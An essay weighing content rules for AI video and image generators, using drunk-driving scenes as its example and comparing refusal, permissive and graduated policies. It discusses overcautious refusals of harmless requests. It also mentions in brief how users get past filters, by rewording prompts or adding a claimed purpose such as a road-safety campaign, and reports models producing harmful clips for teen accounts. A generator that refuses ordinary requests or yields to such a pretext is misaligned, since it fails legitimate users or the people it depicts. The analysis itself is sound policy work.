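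Jang argued that a company's staff shouldn't decide what people may create, because they can't foresee everything people will want to make. She also thought it was a mistake to require that small everyday pleasures be justified against hypothetical disasters. Cautious staff can see the harm from a permitted picture, but they tend to overlook the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents because nobody sees them. One of her examples was that the model used to refuse to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive.

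Jang's treatment of hate symbols is more relevant to drunk driving. OpenAI decided against a complete ban on swastikas because they appear in educational and cultural material. It worked on better ways to detect harmful uses instead. Drunk driving scenes have many more legitimate uses than swastikas do, so the same reasoning supports allowing them. But Jang worked for a company that gains when people use its products more. Her test also requires someone to identify the real-world harm, which is difficult when the evidence on imitation is so uncertain.

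OpenAI's written rules from early 2025, which it has since revised, drew a similar line. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, they prohibited facilitating or encouraging illicit behaviour but allowed gore in appropriate contexts. Runway's revision of November 2026 extended much the same principle to film violence. gen-ai.news pointed out that this has a practical benefit, because studios can't plan a production around a tool if they can't predict what it will refuse.

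Free expression groups generally favour allowing lawful material, though they have written mainly about chatbots and generative AI as a whole. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a research group, wanted generators to refuse child exploitation material and detailed instructions for mass shootings. It complained of too little discussion of "lawful but awful" content, a phrase that fits a tasteless drunk driving sketch.

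Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the same group, urged AI companies to adopt a culture of free speech guided by international human rights. In their article, which KnowTechie reposted, they argued that users have a good deal of control over what they see because the output depends on their prompts. That is truer of a chatbot's answer, which usually stays with the person who asked, than of a video that thousands of strangers may come across in a feed.

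Refusing to generate a drunk driving scene limits human expression, even if only on one company's tool, because a person chooses the scene and describes it. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, rejected the free speech argument altogether in a radio interview about Grok. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," he said, according to Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025).

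### Letting the answer depend on the circumstances

OpenAI used a version of the graduated rule on Sora before closing it. It had stricter rules for teenagers and real faces, and it applied tighter policies to video than to still images because video was more realistic and added motion and sound. OpenAI could therefore treat a cartoon of a drunk driver differently from a lifelike clip of one.

Adobe allows some depictions of violence if they suit the age of a service's intended audience and the visibility setting of the work. It bars certain combinations of moderate violence and gore from highly visible areas, and it never permits promoting or glorifying violence. The policy doesn't cover reckless driving, but a company could write a similar one for it.

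The argument for a graduated rule is that the harm a clip does depends on who sees it and whom it shows. A clip of a drunk man laughing as he drives home at night is close to harmless on the phone of the adult who made it. It may be harmful in a feed for fifteen-year-olds, and it could ruin a neighbour's reputation if the driver has that neighbour's face.

However, the rule depends on the company judging both the user's age and the scene correctly. If it estimated ages correctly for 90 percent of requests and classified scenes correctly for 80 percent, and the errors were independent, it would get both right for only 72 percent. Users would also find the rule harder to predict, because two people could type the same words and get different results.

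### Films, rival tools and unknown purposes

Opponents of refusal often point out that films already show drunk driving and worse. Film regulators mostly deal with risky behaviour by describing it. New Zealand's Classification Office lists "dangerous behaviour" in *The Runner* and explains that a character jumps off a bridge onto a ship. The Government of Alberta's *Search movie ratings* notes occasional alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use in an action comedy based on a Stephen King novel, but rates it 14A for violence and coarse language. It seems odd for a generator to refuse a ten-second clip of something a cinema can show with a short note.

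Critics usually reply that a generator makes such scenes personal and instant. With a film, the actor agrees to play a drunk driver, production takes months, and officials can watch the result before children do. Issa's *What is OpenAI Sora App and is it Safe for Kids?* quotes the Washington Post columnist, who wrote that anyone on Sora with access to a person's likeness could "type a few words" and have a clip in minutes. Public Citizen similarly complained about "frictionless" creation.

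This reply justifies stricter rules for scenes showing real people, whose consent a film-maker would normally need. It is a much weaker reason to refuse scenes with an invented driver. The speed of generation could still matter, because it lets people make far more of these scenes, but limiting how widely feeds spread them would address that problem more directly.

Another objection to refusal is that people will use a different tool. Michigan Public's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal.'* (2025), an NPR report, quoted a former OpenAI engineer who defended the app's launch by saying, "If OpenAI didn't release Sora, someone else would have." Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok, thought it was only a matter of time before someone launched a similar app with no safety rules. Both were talking about deepfakes, not dangerous acts. In tests,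 open models such as LTX-2 rarely failed to produce harmful content, which suggests that both were right about the availability of less restricted tools.

Many people accept whatever a product does by default. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs. Changing the default answer took one click, yet 42 percent agreed to be donors when they had to opt in and 82 percent when they had to opt out. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research.

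Getting around a refusal takes more effort than unticking a pre-ticked box, because the user has to reword the prompt or find another generator. But he also probably cares more about getting his video than people care about a hypothetical form. Someone set on humiliating a classmate is more likely to keep trying than someone who wanted a quick joke, so refusal should reduce the number of casual drunk driving clips more than it reduces targeted abuse.

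Competition can also weaken a company's defaults. Another former OpenAI employee told NPR that companies "will bend the rules to stay competitive" and that it was legitimate to worry about safety protections eroding. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that xAI's looser limits on images might put pressure on OpenAI. If every company loosens its rules because it expects the others to, the prediction that someone will make the video becomes partly self-fulfilling.

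The hardest objection to answer is that a generator can't determine why someone wants a scene, since a prankster and a film student can type identical prompts. A filter can still check the framing, such as whether anyone gets hurt, whether the driver faces consequences and whether the clip tells viewers to try it themselves.

Framing is easy to misread, though. In September 2026 the writer Sam Illingworth posted a TikTok video warning about a trend in which people shared sinister clips of the Cat in the Hat outside homes and schools, some AI-generated and some carrying threats. Illingworth (2026) recounts in *Your Own Record Will Not Save You* that TikTok removed the video. Illingworth believes the system correctly recognised the threats but drew the wrong conclusion, and doesn't know whether a person ever watched the video. A filter could make the same mistake with a safety advertisement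 that opens with a cheerful drunk driver. If the generator refuses drunk driving scenes by default, that mistake blocks the advertisement. If the company allows depiction, the more likely mistake is letting through a clip that celebrates drunk driving.

### Six prompts under the three rules

The table applies each rule to six kinds of request. The answers are inferences from the logic of the rules, since no company has published such a list.

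| Request | Refusal by default | Allowing depiction | Graduated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film scene in which a drunk father drives home and crashes | Allow under an exception for fiction | Allow | Allow for adults, with less gore for teenagers |
| A safety advertisement in which a drunk driver hits a cyclist | Allow under an exception for education | Allow | Allow, including in public feeds |
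| Drunk friends cheer as one of them steers with his feet | Refuse | Allow, unless it urges viewers to copy it | Allow adults to make it privately, refuse teenagers |
| A named classmate driving drunk | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fake police footage of a real person failing a breath test | Refuse | Refuse, except perhaps for obvious satire | Refuse if it looks real |
| A friendly mechanic explains how to beat a breath test | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

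All three rules would block the clip of the classmate. She is a real person who probably hasn't agreed to appear in it, and she may well be a child. If she is, Runway's ban on showing minors in dangerous acts would also apply. A July 2026 Common Sense Media survey found that sexual deepfakes often involve friends, former partners and classmates, which suggests that teenagers target people they know.

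Enforcing the refusal is harder than agreeing on it. If the user types only a first name, the filter can't tell whether it refers to a real person, and the generator will invent a face. The clip could still hurt a classmate if the user posts it with her full name and the face resembles hers. An uploaded photograph gives the filter much more information.

The rules also lead to the same decision on advice for beating a breath test, because it is instruction even when a fictional mechanic gives it. A comedy in which a drunk driver sucks on a coin, fails the test anyway and gets arrested is depiction, so supporters of allowing depiction would accept it. Many popular tricks for beating the test don't work, but a convincing clip about one could still persuade somebody that it was safe to drive.

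Fake police footage causes more disagreement than the table suggests, because consent can be broad or narrow. The columnist had let his friends use his face, so a company that accepts general permission would let them generate a video of him being arrested. Under a graduated rule, the company could ask him to approve embarrassing scenes separately. Sora was slow to restrict such scenes. In October 2025, NPR reported that celebrity videos had become harder to make, but prompts for someone being arrested still worked.

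OpenAI let people, including public figures, opt out of appearing in generated images because Jang didn't want the company to decide who was important enough for special protection. A politician who hadn't opted out could therefore appear in a picture of an arrest that its maker called satire. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. Requiring permission first is much safer for realistic footage of a crime, and OpenAI later promised rights holders that default on Sora.

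Every rule allows the film scene and the safety advertisement, but under refusal by default the filter has to recognise them as exceptions. If the filter accepts whatever purpose a user states in the prompt, anyone can get a drunk stunt by adding "for a road-safety campaign", and if it doesn't, it will block real campaigners. A company could verify organisations in advance, which would work for a charity but not for a student with an assignment due the next day.

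The rules differ most clearly on the cheerful stunt. They divide in the same way on the running example, "a drunk man laughs as he drives home at night", because it is cheerful and gives no purpose. A company that refuses by default blocks it, while one that allows depiction generates it. Under a graduated rule, an adult gets the clip, but a public feed might not carry it.

### Warnings, private clips and other milder measures

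A company can show a warning to the person making a clip or to the people watching it. Some evidence supports warning makers. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) tested a message on Twitter that asked users to reconsider before posting something that software had judged offensive. Users cancelled 9 percent of those posts and revised 22 percent. People who received the messages posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than a control group.

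That is a small but real effect for a measure that blocks nobody. It may not carry over to drunk driving scenes, because someone who asks for a comic clip hasn't lost his temper and has less reason to reconsider. OpenAI is also using messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026. Those messages address a much more serious subject and target people who may be about to harm a child.

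Warnings to viewers have a weaker record. Bushman and Stack (1996) found that warning labels made violent television programmes more attractive, so a label such as "dangerous behaviour, do not copy" might make a stunt more appealing. Labels that identify a video as fake don't fully protect the person in it either. In three experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even after an explicit warning that it was fake. The researchers couldn't rule out that the design of the task contributed to this. Still, a label on the columnist's fake arrest might not have fully protected him.

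Altering a scene is more intrusive. The generator could replace a real person at the wheel with an invented one, turn lifelike footage into a cartoon, or end the drive with flashing police lights. The police lights might discourage viewers from imitating the driver, but anyone who reposts the clip can cut the ending. Rewording a prompt also often changes its meaning, so a company that alters scenes should at least tell users what it changed and let them decline the new version.

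Keeping a clip private works much better as a safeguard for comic drunk driving scenes than for fakes of real people. At the invented rate used earlier, one extra drunk driver for every 10,000 viewers, a clip seen by only 20 friends would add 0.002 drunk drivers. But a fake of a classmate can do most of its damage with 20 viewers if they are all in her class.

Private clips also don't reliably stay private. Good Morning America cited experts who noted that people could easily move Sora videos to TikTok or YouTube, where children of any age could watch them. According to Common Sense Media, users could easily get around Sora's measures against downloading videos of other people's cameos. Limits on sharing mainly reduce how many people see a clip in a feed, but do little to stop someone who has decided to pass it on.

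Limits for teenagers have wide support. Even Jang, who favoured loosening the rules for adults, wanted stronger protections for under-18s. But the available tests give little reason to trust how companies have applied these limits. In Ekō's test of Sora, a teenage account produced a video of a young girl snorting Percocet, an opioid painkiller, and the feed recommended violent animations within minutes of sign-up. Common Sense Media judged even Grok's Kids Mode an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

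Parental controls did not make up for this. Parents couldn't see what their teenagers were making on Sora. On ChatGPT, alerts about suicide or self-harm often reached parents more than 24 hours late in Common Sense Media's tests. These are failures of particular products, so they don't show that age limits can't work. A complete age limit on video generation, like the one Google had in March 2026, is easier to enforce than a special filter for teenagers because the company only has to get the age right, but it also prevents a sixteen-year-old from making a safety film for school.

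Appeals are meant to correct the errors that remain. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that accountability has to keep pace with automated moderation. They begin with leaked Meta documents about mistakes the company's algorithms made in detecting terrorist content. They write about social media, but a generator's filters raise the same concern.

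gen-ai.news expects trust in Runway's new system for reporting filter errors to depend on how quickly and openly the company responds. Gao and colleagues found that users of other AI tools were often frustrated by poor support after a refusal. An appeal that takes a week is useless to someone who wanted a joke for a party that evening, though it could still help a charity planning a campaign.

Companies could make appeals more useful by publishing how many they receive and grant for each kind of scene. If reviewers granted most appeals about drunk driving, that would be good evidence that the rule or the filter was too strict, though the figures would leave out people who never appeal. People shown in clips need a separate, much faster process. A student who finds a fake video of herself driving drunk needs the company to remove it within hours, before the rest of the school sees it.
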